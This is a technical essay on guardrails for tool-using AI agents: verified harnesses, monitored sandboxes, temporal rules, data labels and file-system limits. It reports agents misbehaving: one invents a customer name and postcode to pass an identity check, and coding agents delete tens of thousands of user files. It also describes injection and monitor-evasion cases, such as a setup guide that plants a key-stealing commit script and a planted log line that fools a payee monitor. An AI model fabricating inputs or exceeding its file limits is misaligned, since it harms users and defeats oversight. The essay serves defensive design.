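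Tether also blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope, meaning those where it had traced all the actions involved. The 100 per cent figure is therefore evidence about the rules and the tracing, but it assumes complete mediation. The excluded runs include commands that send requests to a database or background service. Sistla and colleagues say that Tether can detect and block these requests but cannot follow their effects in detail.

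The verified harness and the monitored virtual machine compare as follows:

| | Verified harness (Moon and Varshney) | Monitored virtual machine (Hempel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of checking | A typed action, such as "read this path" | A file operation or network request |
| What it establishes | Every modelled event complies with the policy | No effect gets out before the monitor releases it |
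| Basis | Machine-checked proof | Argument from the design, with tests of the implementation |
| Main assumption | No effect avoids the typed interface | The virtual machine has no unmonitored exit |
| Treatment of a shell command | One call to an approved tool | The file and network operations that the command causes |

For the payments assistant, the cap belongs in the harness, where the recipient and the amount are separate, labelled values. At the boundary of the virtual machine, the same payment is a web request in whatever format the bank uses. A rule at that boundary that blocks direct connections to the bank stops a script from paying Ana without going through the gate. This arrangement still depends on the isolation, which sometimes fails. Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine from their claims, and Sistla and colleagues likewise exclude attacks on the kernel.

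### Tools that do more than they say

A harness can also miss effects when a tool's description is wrong. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) gives the example of a tool called `write_file`. Its description says that it writes content to a file at a given path, but its code first sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. Even this might be a leak for a company with secret source code, but the typed interface records only a call to `write_file`.

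The Brown approach starts by automatically analyzing every possible execution of the tool's code. This analysis produces a synopsis, a short list of the effects each input can influence. For `write_file`, the path and the content both influence a file write, and the content also influences a network write. The software that runs the agent compares the synopsis with the user's policy before allowing a call.

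This comparison is too coarse by itself. The path arrives only when the agent calls the tool, so the analysis has to assume that the tool might write anywhere, and a policy of "write only in the workspace" would block every call. Adam and colleagues ask the tool's developer to wrap the file write in a small sandbox. The agent's software sends limits with each call, and the sandbox blocks writes to any path outside them.

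The developer could forget the sandbox or ignore the limits, so a second pass of the analysis checks that no unwrapped effects remain and that nothing in the tool's code can change the limits. In the example, the metrics call remains unwrapped, so a policy that forbids network writes for sensitive code would still block the tool. When the tool runs on someone else's server, the user also needs proof that the server is running the analyzed code. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware confirms which program is running.

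Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. It allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. A single sandbox around the whole tool server, with one fixed policy, made the right decision in only three of the six cases. The designers chose the six cases themselves, so the test is only a demonstration, and they call the results preliminary. The prototype also received a suitable policy for each request, which a real user would have to obtain.

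The analysis works on tools written in Rust. Many tools are written in Python and JavaScript, for which Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms. The analysis stops wherever a tool hands work to a shell, a database or a web service. The prototype can restrict which domains a tool contacts, but it can't distinguish reading a post on a social network from publishing one.

### An inventory of effects

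All of these systems assume complete mediation, so someone has to verify it for each deployment. One way is to list every channel through which the agent could change the world and note which check covers it. The list below starts with the channels that the agent's developers can see most easily.

1. **Tools.** List every tool, including those that run on the model provider's servers, and record what its code does as well as what its description promises. If a tool runs code that the agent can influence, enter it as "anything its process can reach".

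2. **Credentials.** Search for every password, key and login session that the agent's processes can read, and ask what somebody could do with it from another computer. If the bank accepts the password directly, that password is a way around the gate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a cloud system that closes such routes: the cloud's interfaces reject changes made with any credential except the gate's own. Credentials with more authority than the task needs are a further problem, even when only the gate holds them.

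3. **Network routes.** Block all outgoing traffic except to the gate, then list the exceptions people have made. Brooker, in *Agent Safety is a Box*, calls the gateway "the singular hole in the box" because the surrounding system stops packets to any other address. (Brooker is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, and describes his employer's product.) The connection to the model provider is an exception that belongs on the list, since the agent's prompts travel over it.

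4. **Child processes and background services.** Programs that the agent starts normally inherit its sandbox, but services that were already running do not. A command inside the sandbox may be able to ask such a service to delete files or start another program with the service's own permissions. List each service the agent can contact.

5. **Other agents.** A message to another agent can cause anything that agent is able to do. Ferrando points out that a gate can block an outgoing request, but that progress reports from a remote agent give no control over it. Either the other agent has its own gate with suitable rules, or its powers belong on this inventory. Approvals also have to stay attached to their task. In one of Ferrando's experiments, the gate stopped all six unsafe requests when it recorded which incident each approval was for, and let one through when it did not.

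6. **Scheduled jobs and other code that runs later.** Look for places where the agent can write something that another process will execute, such as a nightly job, a startup file or a build script. Hempel and colleagues describe a malicious setup guide that gets an agent to install a script which runs at every commit and tries to send out the user's private key. In Kairos the commit happens inside the virtual machine, so the monitor can refuse the transfer. If the user made the commit later on an ordinary computer, the script would run outside any gate.

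For each entry, either the gate checks the effect, a lower layer blocks it, or neither happens and the route is open. The team can close an open route or narrow the claim. For instance, suppose a bookkeeping script on another server can also pay Ana, and the agent can edit that script. The claim "the agent pays nobody more than 500 dollars a day" is then false until someone removes the agent's write access to the script.

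The team should also test the routes it believes are closed, for example by running a script inside the sandbox that tries to reach the bank. If the script succeeds, the inventory is wrong. A failure rules out only that one attempt, and Anderson held that when a team of attackers finds no flaw, the security of the system is unknown. The team should recheck the inventory whenever a tool, credential or scheduled job is added or changed, because any of these can open a new route.

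## Writing rules for sequences of actions

Once every effect goes through a gate, somebody has to decide what the gate should refuse. Harm can come from a single call or from a sequence of calls that are each harmless. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a calendar and to send email, but it can cause harm by copying something from the calendar into an email. A team that starts from its list of tools tends to write rules only about single calls, such as "never delete a table".

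### From a loss to a rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from the losses an agent could cause instead. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields for finding hazards in how the parts of a system interact. A team lists the people the agent affects, what each of them values, and the loss corresponding to each value. The team then works out which system behaviours could cause each loss, and writes requirements to prevent the losses that matter most.

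In one example, a calendar agent has tools to list events, update them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. There is no attacker, and every tool works correctly. The user values privacy, so the loss is the leak of private information, caused by sending an email that contains private details. The requirement is that notification emails contain only essential details of the event and give no private reason for the change unless the user authorises it.

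Software can't evaluate "private reason", so a gate can't enforce this requirement directly. Doshi and colleagues replace it with a rule about data. An event's details are private from anyone not attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. Bob isn't attending the medical appointment, so its title can't go into his email. The rule doesn't require anyone to recognise that the title is sensitive, but it would protect a trip to the dentist just as strictly.

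The second requirement from the same analysis is that attendees hear promptly about changes. The corresponding rule is that the agent must send every attendee one email directly after each update. A gate can enforce this only in part, by refusing all other calls until the agent has sent the emails.

The two rules can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention that a conservative way to protect privacy is to forbid email once the agent has listed the events. An agent that lists events to find the clash could then never send the notification that the second rule requires. It's therefore worth checking that at least one complete run of an ordinary task satisfies all the rules.

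### Authentication before access, enforced in four ways

τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve customers of a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The shop's policy tells the agent to confirm a customer's identity, by email address or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. The loss to prevent is that a stranger reads a customer's order. As a rule about actions:

If the agent reads order *o* at step *t*, then at some step *t′* < *t* it looked up a customer, and the lookup returned the owner of *o*.

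Four existing systems show different ways to enforce or check this safety property.

AgentSpec, a rule language for agents, takes the simplest approach. Each rule names a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when an agent makes a call to read an order, a rule can check for an earlier successful lookup and reject the call if there wasn't one. If the harness runs this check every time, the agent can't read an order without that lookup, provided the code that evaluates the condition is correct. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, say that such rules cannot refer to the data behind a tool, such as who owns an order. In their tests, agents built on open-weight models complied with the policies 82 per cent of the time with AgentSpec and 38 per cent without it. However, they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, and AgentSpec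 is a rival to their own system.

The Agent-C system records the inputs and outputs of each call, along with relevant stored data. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C turns the rule, the record and the proposed call into a logical formula. An automatic solver then determines whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rule. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. With open-weight models, Agent-C can run this check during generation and rewind the output to the start of the call, but with commercial models it has to request a new answer. After a set number of failures, Agent-C issues an error message in place of the call.

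Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant record stays compliant after any call that Agent-C allows. They also prove that every run that ends normally complies as a whole. The theorem doesn't cover runs that end in an error state, so such a run could break a rule about later actions, such as "close every file you open", by leaving a file open. The proofs assume that the functions that fetch stored data, which the tools' developers write, are correct and that no other process changes the data. In a real shop, an employee might break the second assumption by merging two customer accounts between the check and the read.

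A rule may also need a time limit, for instance that the customer authenticated within the last eight hours. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) expresses such rules in a language called metric first-order temporal logic and checks them against a log using an existing program, MonPoly. In one example, an action complies six hours after its authorisation but is a violation after 40 hours. Kekatos and colleagues had to write this log themselves, because none of the three collections of recorded agent runs they examined contains timestamps.

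One version of MonPoly has an algorithm with a machine-checked proof, so its result for a given log and rule is about as trustworthy as software can be, but it does not check whether the log itself is accurate. This study only replayed old records, so MonPoly acted as a monitor and never stopped an agent.

An ordering rule can become a simple ban when the event it requires never occurs in the recorded runs. Kekatos and colleagues tested the rule that a risky action needs an earlier approval. On recorded runs of GPT-4o from the AgentDojo benchmark, it flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. The user in AgentDojo speaks only once, at the start, so the record never contains an approval, and the rule amounts to "no risky actions". A narrower rule for the banking tasks flagged only payments to people who did not appear in earlier account data.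 It flagged 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, compared with 44 per cent for a ban on all unapproved payments, but detection of attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) moves part of the check to before the first call. The model writes a plan as a small program with tool calls and branches, and Dafny checks every path through it. A plan fails if any path reads an order without a lookup. The model then gets a diagnosis and can try again, up to eight times in the experiments. If no plan passes, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one, and the agent can also depart from its plan, so a gate checks each call against the same rules while the agent works.

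The proof for a verified plan covers every path, provided each tool follows its contract, which states what the tool needs and what it returns. If a result contradicts the contract, Soteria aborts the run, but only after the call has taken effect. Most of the enforcement comes from the gate. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verified plans had 12 violations without the gate and none with it.

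All four approaches assume that the rules are correct. He and colleagues had a language model draft their rules, then compared them with the policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark. This manual check looks necessary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of machine translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

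### Labels that record where data came from

The calendar agent's privacy rule restricts the flow of information, so it can't be checked from a single trace. Schneider's substitute, forbidding sending after reading, would stop this agent from doing its job. A less drastic option is to give each piece of data a label that records its origin and who may see it. Anything computed from several pieces inherits the strictest of their labels. The gate then only has to check whether the label on the email's contents allows the recipient to see them.

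The model makes this difficult because tool results normally go into its context, the text it works from, and anything it writes afterwards may depend on all of that text. A cautious system therefore has to give the whole context the strictest label of anything in it. Once the model has read the calendar, this has the same effect as Schneider's rule.

One way around this is to keep private values out of the model's context. The model works with a placeholder such as "event 7", and ordinary software fills in the value later. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, uses a similar separation. One model writes a short program from the user's request alone, and a second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the values before each tool call.

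Labels block some harmless messages, because text can be derived from private data without revealing any of it. They can also miss a leak. An email containing only "Could we move to three?" lets Bob infer that the user is busy at noon, so the team has to decide whether that information counts as private.

Someone also has to supply the labels. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which such labels are minimal and optional. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels on every tool that state what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A gate could then keep confidential data from any tool that writes to external systems, and ask the user when a label is "unsure".

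Doshi and colleagues tested a model of this design in Alloy, a program that searches all traces up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a leak of private data into an outside email. With the rules, it found none. This result covers only short traces of a simplified model, since they have not yet built the gate. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If a calendar service marked every title as public, private titles could leak even though every check passed.

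### What blocking does to the task

After a refusal, an agent may find a permitted way to finish, give up, or repeat the same request. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two fairly small open models on 165 τ-bench tasks, running each task three times. In the baseline, every call ran directly. In the strictest set-up, the same model also acted as a verifier, checking each proposed call against the policy and returning rejected calls with a reason.

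For the larger model in the shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1 per cent of non-compliant proposals. (The paper's introduction gives this as a share of episodes, but the definition uses proposals.) The share of tasks completed rose only from 21.2 to 21.5 per cent, and the share completed without a violation from zero to 0.6 per cent. The verifier set-ups also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Sah and colleagues call this overhead the verifier tax.

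They conclude that verifiers recognise violations well and that agents recover badly. But the verifier probably also failed to recognise many of the violations that a later audit found, most of which involved identifiers that the agent had not obtained from the shop's records. Of the shop tasks that the larger model completed under the strictest verifier, 97 per cent still contained a violation, which would be unlikely if the verifier had really stopped 94 per cent of violations. After a rejection, the verifier usually accepted the agent's next proposal, since more than 95 per cent of rejections were not immediately followed by another. The verifier also let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 episodes. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication.

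Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking forbidden actions can help agents complete tasks. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the policy forbids it. Four short programs read the database before each change and refuse forbidden ones, such as cancelling a booking that doesn't qualify. With the small model gpt-4o-mini, success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent across 250 runs. A second experiment with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a program refused a change, where success rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent.

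The explanation is that the benchmark defines success as the database ending up in the right state. A forbidden cancellation puts it in the wrong state, and because the tool returns no error, the agent doesn't find out. If the tool refuses the request, the database stays correct and the agent learns that something is wrong. Reddy and colleagues found no gain from adding gates where the tools already refuse forbidden requests, as in the τ²-bench shop.

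Their gates always make the same decision on the same input, but the decision can be wrong. When they compared blocked calls with the benchmark's reference solutions, the cancellation gate was right all 161 times, while the baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the gain in success. However, removing it from a five-gate version lowered success by only 2 points, and removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6, so the evidence for the overall gain is stronger than the evidence that the cancellation gate caused most of it. The gates also allow the call if they crash, which breaks one of Ferrando's conditions for a guarantee.

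Soteria produced the largest gains. On 207 tasks with four models, its success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best competing set-up, and it had no violations. Runs with a violation don't count as successes, which accounts for part of the gap. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the airline tasks, the unguarded agent completed 58 per cent, but only 30 per cent without a violation. Soteria completed 70 per cent without a violation, but only 12 points of that 40-point gain came from completing more tasks. On a third benchmark, with long tasks on files and documents, the unguarded Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks than Soteria (30.2 against 18.6 per cent), but only 11.6 per cent without a violation.

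The result of "no violations" also needs some care, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the gate enforced. They corrected some of these rules and added others while auditing the results. The count would miss violations of any policy clause that no rule covers.

The following table gives one result from each study, in per cent of tasks without and with the check:

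| | Sah and colleagues | Reddy and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks a call | A language model | Programs that read the database | A verified plan, then a program |
| Agent's model and tasks | GPT-OSS-20B, shop | gpt-4o-mini, airline | Claude Opus 4.6, airline |
| Completed | 21.2 → 21.5 | 29.6 → 42.0 | 64.0 → 88.0 |
| Completed without a violation | 0.0 → 0.6 | Not reported separately | 52.0 → 88.0 |

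The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the studies suggest two reasons why the results diverge. First, a program that reads the database can establish whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, but a model that reads the conversation cannot verify that an identifier is genuine. Second, a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, so blocking it can raise the success rate. Skipping an identity check often leaves the database in the state the benchmark requires, so blocking that violation mainly adds work.

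Exact checks alone don't guarantee an improvement. When He and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 with AgentSpec rules, success without violations rose from 52 to 56 per cent on the airline tasks but fell from 46.5 to 37.7 per cent on the shop tasks. Soteria reached 90.4 per cent on the shop tasks. Among other additions, it lists the plan's remaining steps, so an agent can see what to do next when the gate refuses its call. Soteria costs about 80 cents per airline task with Opus, compared with 32 cents for the unguarded agent.

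### False arguments that satisfy a rule

In one of Sah and colleagues' baseline runs, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give identifying details, and asked if there was another way to verify. The agent made up the name John Doe and the postcode 12345 and entered them in the lookup tool. The tool accepted them and gave the agent access to an account, and the benchmark scored the run as a success.

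A rule that requires a successful lookup before any access would have allowed this. Agent-C's version also requires the lookup to return the owner of the order, which stops an agent from looking up one customer and reading another's order. But it places no condition on where the name and postcode came from. In the terms used earlier:

- S: the agent reads an order only after a successful lookup of its owner.
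- E: the details in the lookup came from the person in the conversation, and only the customer knows them.
- R: no stranger reads a customer's order.

R follows from S and E, but the agent made the first half of E false by inventing the details.

The shop's refund policy has a similar gap. Refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues encode this as a condition that the payment method either matches the one on the order or has an identifier containing "gift_card". An invented identifier containing "gift_card" would satisfy the condition, so the rule relies on the refund tool to check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

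Sah and colleagues propose that a gate reject any identifier that earlier tool calls did not return. Taken literally, this rule would also block the first lookup, because its details have to come from the customer. The gate could also accept identifiers that appear in the customer's messages. This check needs only a text search, and it would have blocked "John Doe" because the customer had never written that name.

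It isn't enough for a value to appear somewhere in the record, though. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the records of banking runs their payee rule had flagged, making the attacker look like an existing payee. The rule then missed 94 per cent of those runs. When they changed the rule to trust a payee only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had made, the planted line no longer worked. Detection and false alarms stayed the same. The stricter rule would still fail against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

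Tracing values to their source doesn't stop a stranger from impersonating a customer by typing in the customer's email address. To prevent this, the team can move authentication out of the agent. The customer signs in with a password or a one-time code before the conversation starts, and the harness fills in the customer number on every call, so the agent can't invent one. E is then just the assumption that only the customer can sign in.

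## Limiting which files an agent can change

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He had given it eleven repair jobs on software that analyses historical stock-option data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror, and the agent started by clearing out the old mirror.

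The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files, which the agent was right to delete, and 614 junctions that led back to the live project. A junction is a Windows folder that looks ordinary but leads to a folder elsewhere on the computer. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report on the case, the agent wrote its own Python script for the job, and the script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to. In total, 55,550 files were deleted. All of this rests on the developer's own account, in a Reddit post that is no longer available.

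The script probably followed two sensible rules the whole time. The first was to delete only at paths that begin with the mirror's folder. A script that starts in the mirror and works down builds each path by adding a name to the previous one, so a live file behind a junction gets a path like `mirror\data\prices.csv`, which the rule allows. The second was never to follow a symbolic link, which is an entry that stores the path of another file or folder. Centrum.cz reports that the script had a safeguard against following symbolic links, but Windows doesn't count a junction as one. Either rule protects the live files only if nothing else in the mirror leads to them, and the mirror contained 614 junctions that did.

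Holmquist (2015) had already reported to Python's developers, in *os.walk always follows Windows junctions*, that the function for listing everything below a folder entered junctions even with link-following switched off. Python's test for links also returned "false" for a junction. The agent's script may have used the listing function, which would explain the result, but this is a guess. Python's ready-made function for deleting a whole folder avoids the problem because it treats junctions like symbolic links, as Sun (2021) explains in *shutil.rmtree follows junctions on windows*. Calling it once would have removed the 614 junctions and left the live project alone.

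### Paths and the files they reach

A path is text that the operating system follows, name by name, to reach a file. The same path can reach different files at different times, so checking its text doesn't establish which file an agent will change, and the harm depends on that file.

A path's text doesn't always show which file it leads to. A relative path such as `data/prices.csv` starts from the program's current folder, so the same text can lead to different files. A mount attaches one folder tree at a point inside another, and the path doesn't show where. In the discussion of Holmquist's report, Eryk Sun explains that Windows replaces a symbolic link with its target as it reads a path but keeps a junction's name in place. A link containing `..` ("go up one folder") can therefore lead to different places depending on whether the path to it goes through a symbolic link or a junction.

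A file can also have two equally valid names, called hard links. Deleting one leaves the file available under the other, but overwriting the file through one changes what appears under both. A check for symbolic links won't detect hard links, because neither name is a pointer to the other.

An obvious improvement is to work out r(p, t) first and check that instead of the text. This would have caught the junctions. But if the program checks at time t₁ and deletes at time t₂, the check is only good if r(p, t₁) = r(p, t₂). A 2008 discussion on Python's issue tracker gives an example in which a program is deleting the folder `/a/b`, which contains `c` and `d`:

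1. The program removes `/a/b/c`.
2. The operating system pauses it.
3. Another process replaces `/a/b` with a link to a different folder that also contains a `d`.
4. The program resumes and removes `/a/b/d`, which is now somebody else's folder.

One participant suggested recording the identity of every object on a first pass and comparing them on a second, but called his own suggestion blunt and ineffective. It shortens the gap without closing it. An agent could open such a gap by accident if it starts a background build that replaces folders while a clean-up is running.

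The way to close the gap is to resolve the name once and then act on the opened object. When a program opens a file or folder, the operating system gives it a handle, which keeps referring to the same object even if someone later changes the path. The program checks the object behind the handle and uses that handle for the operation. On Linux a program deletes a name from a folder, not an opened file, so here it has to keep the folder open. A safe tool for clearing the mirror would work like this:

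1. Open the mirror once and keep it open.
2. Look at each entry in the open folder without following it.
3. If the entry is a symbolic link or a junction, remove the link itself and go no further.
4. If it is an ordinary folder, open it from the folder already open, refuse links and mounts while doing so, and repeat from step 2 inside it.
5. If it is a file, remove its name from the open folder.

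If another process turns a folder into a link between steps 2 and 4, opening it fails and nothing is lost. The Linux system call `openat2` can refuse any path that leaves a given folder, passes through a symbolic link or crosses into another mount.

Step 3 needs a test that recognises junctions. The Windows code in *win symlink*, from Google's Cobalt project, checks each folder for a "reparse point", the mechanism behind both junctions and symbolic links. If it finds one, it removes the link instead of entering it. *Add isjunction methods for checking if a path is a junction* gave Python a separate test for junctions.

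A tool that writes to files must also handle hard links. The file system keeps a count of each file's names, so the tool can refuse to overwrite a file that has more than one. This will block some legitimate edits, because some package managers use hard links to share library files between projects.

### Checking the command, the tool or the process

Checking the text of a command sometimes works. Willison (2025) quotes a case where Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last argument, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder, and a simple pattern match would have caught it. Such a check probably would not have helped in the junction case, because the command only had to start a Python script, and a reviewer who opened the script would have found a safeguard against links in it.

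A check inside the tool can follow the five steps above and establish that the tool never deletes anything outside the mirror. The agent can still write its own script, so this guarantee covers the agent as a whole only if the tool is its only way to reach files, a condition called complete mediation.

The third place is the operating system's kernel, which every process must go through to open or delete a file. On Linux, a kernel feature called Landlock lets an ordinary program give up some of its own rights. Salaün (2026) describes the procedure in *Landlock*, the kernel's documentation. A launcher lists the kinds of file access to be controlled, opens each folder the agent may use, and grants rights on it. The launcher then applies the rules to itself and starts the agent. Every process that the agent starts inherits the rules and can add stricter ones but can't remove any.

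These checks establish different things about reading, writing and deleting:

| Where the check sits | Reading | Writing | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command text | No command that names a listed file runs | No command that matches a listed pattern runs | The same, so a script can still delete anything |
| File tool that acts on handles | The tool reads only inside the tree | The tool writes only inside the tree, if it also refuses files with several names | The tool removes names only inside the tree |
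| Kernel rules on the process (Landlock) | No process of the agent opens a file without the right to read it, but sizes and dates stay visible | No process opens a file for writing, or empties it, without the right to do so, but owners and permissions can still change | No process removes or renames a file in a folder without the right to do so |

Landlock would have saved the developer's files if the 614 pointers had been symbolic links on a Linux machine and the agent had been given write access only to the mirror. The kernel would have followed each link to the live project, found no rule allowing deletion there, and refused all 48,218 deletions.

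Landlock would allow the deletions if the pointers were bind mounts, which make one folder appear in a second place and are probably the closest thing Linux has to a junction. Salaün explains that Landlock allows an access if any rule along the path allows it. The path to a live folder mounted inside the mirror runs through the mirror, so the mirror's rule would also cover the live folder. A process under Landlock's file rules can't create mounts, so the launcher can search the permitted folders for mounts beforehand and not start the agent if it finds one. A process outside the sandbox could still add one later.

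Landlock rules can only grant access, so they can't open a whole project and then exclude `.git`, the hidden folder where Git keeps its stored versions. Salaün recommends granting rights as far down the directory tree as possible. A launcher could allow writing in `src` and `tests` and leave `.git` read-only, but then the agent couldn't create a new file at the top level of the project.

Landlock has other gaps that matter for a written claim. Files that were already open when the rules took effect are exempt, so the launcher should close any the agent doesn't need. Landlock also can't yet control changes to a file's owner or permissions. If the agent's account owns a web server's settings file, the agent can bring the site down by making the file unreadable to the server, without changing the file's contents.

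Landlock also treats emptying a file as a separate right from writing to it, and its first two versions couldn't restrict emptying. On a kernel with one of those versions, an agent denied write access by Landlock could still empty a file. Salaün advises programs to apply whatever protections the running kernel supports and carry on without the rest. That is good advice when partial protection is acceptable, but a launcher meant to guarantee that "the agent changes no file outside the mirror" should refuse to start the agent on a kernel that can't enforce this.

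Landlock doesn't exist on Windows, but the developer could have run the agent under a separate user account with no permission to change the live project. Windows checks permissions on the files and folders a junction leads to, so the script could not have changed the project through the junctions.

### Harm through permitted files

Even a perfectly enforced write limit doesn't restrict what an agent does to the files it is allowed to change. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, reports that William Baude of the University of Chicago asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find his current syllabus and a year of notes deleted. Claude needed write access to the notes to change their page numbers, so limiting it to the folder containing them would still have allowed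 much or all of the deletion.

A team could allow writing but forbid deletion, since Landlock treats them as separate rights. This would stop an accident like Baude's, but the agent could still overwrite a file with nonsense. The restriction would also break some ordinary programs. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, and Landlock counts a rename as a removal.

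Some damaging edits look normal, and kernel rules can't detect them because the rules don't cover what the data in a file means. In the options project, an agent might notice that prices are in cents and divide a column by 100. If half of the rows were already in dollars, those rows would now be wrong, but the file would still open and have the right number of lines.

Other programs can spread the effects of a permitted change beyond the files the agent is allowed to change. If the agent's repair to the analysis software added a step that clears "old" data, that step runs outside any sandbox when the developer next starts the program. If a permitted folder synchronises with other computers, a deletion in it reaches all of them within minutes. If a web server publishes a permitted folder, the agent can leak a customer list by saving it there.

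A write limit also doesn't stop the agent from reading data and sending it elsewhere. Landlock can restrict reading, and it can restrict network connections by port number but not by destination. Web traffic normally uses port 443, so a rule that lets the agent reach one website on that port lets it reach all of them. Preventing data from leaving requires a gateway that checks the destination.

### Working on a copy and applying the difference

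A team can let the agent change a copy of the files, list exactly what changed, and apply only the changes that someone approves, so the team doesn't have to predict which changes are harmful. Kairos and Tether both work this way, holding file changes in a temporary layer.

On Linux, OverlayFS can keep an agent's changes separate from the live project. It combines a lower folder, here the live project, with an empty upper folder and shows the two as one merged folder. The agent works in the merged folder and seems to edit the live files, but every change is saved in the upper folder. When the agent deletes a file, OverlayFS records the deletion with a marker in the upper folder and leaves the live file in place.

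The developer with the junctions had asked for nearly this arrangement. It failed because his mirror was only partly a copy. A copy protects the original only if the two share no object that the agent can change:

objects(copy) ∩ objects(live) = ∅

An overlay alone doesn't stop an agent from changing live files, because a symbolic link in the merged folder can point to a live file by its full path. The launcher should add kernel rules that allow writing in the merged folder and nowhere else in the project. Salaün notes that Landlock treats the merged folder and the layers beneath it as separate trees, so write access to one gives no access to the others.

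Here is a small example. A folder contains a list of trades, `trades.csv`:

```
date,option,quantity,price
2026-09-01,CALL100,5,2.35
2026-09-01,CALL100,5,2.35
2026-09-02,CALL100,3,2.40
```

The user asks the agent to remove duplicate rows. The agent finishes, and the comparison gives three differences:

```
trades.csv   line 3 removed:  2026-09-01,CALL100,5,2.35
load.py      line 12 changed: drop_duplicates = False  ->  True
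notes.txt    deleted
```

The user approves the first two changes and rejects the third, since the task gave no reason to delete any notes. The deletion would have been easy to miss in the agent's own summary of its work, but here the user catches it before any notes are lost.

The changes the user approved may still be wrong. Line 3 might be a duplicate, or the company might have bought five identical options twice that day. The difference looks the same in both cases, and only the broker's records could show which is true. The change to `load.py` is a single word, but from now on the program will discard every repeated trade in every file it loads. The user has to know what the program does with the setting to see that. The comparison also doesn't record which files the agent read or what it sent over the network.

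The difference also doesn't show changes made to the live folder after the agent's copy was taken. Suppose the copy dates from 10:00 and a colleague adds a fourth trade to the live file at 10:20. If the harness replaces the live file with the agent's version, the colleague's row disappears, although the approved difference shows only one removed line.

To prevent this, the harness has to compare three versions of each file f: the base version B(f) from which the agent started, the agent's version A(f), and the live version L(f). It applies a change only if L(f) = B(f). Otherwise it stops, or merges the two sets of changes and shows the user a new difference. If L′ is the live folder afterwards, then

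L′(f) = A(f) for every approved file f, and L′(f) = L(f) for every other file.

This means that nothing in the live folder changes except what the user approved. Ordinary software can guarantee this for every change, because it only needs to compare and copy files. The guarantee assumes that the agent can't alter its version after the user has looked at it, so the harness should stop all of the agent's processes and freeze the upper folder before the review. It also assumes that nobody edits a live file between the comparison and the replacement, which is the check-to-use gap again, and that the program applying the changes opens files by the careful procedure described earlier.

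The comparison should also cover every file, along with permissions and link targets. Git's standard comparison leaves out files that the project has told Git to ignore, which often include large data files.

A list of changes can be useful even when it is too long to read. If the agent's script had run on an overlay that covered both the mirror and the live project, the comparison would have listed 55,550 deletions, when the developer expected about 7,300. He would probably have stopped on seeing the total. A running limit of 7,332 deletions would have given much weaker protection, because the script might have deleted that many live files before the limit stopped it.

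### Backups that the agent cannot reach

Unlike most payments and emails, a changed or deleted file can be reversed by restoring an earlier version. With backups, the system must guarantee only that no live file is lost permanently, rather than that the agent never destroys one. This guarantee holds only if the agent can't destroy the backup along with the original.

The developer's Git repository failed this test because the script deleted its stored contents along with the live files. Only the index survived, which listed 7,221 file names but not their contents. At least 40,997 of the deleted files weren't in the index. Many of these must have been Git's own storage, but any that were project data would have been lost even if the repository had survived. According to DonanımHaber's Turkish report, *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, it isn't known how many files the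 developer recovered.

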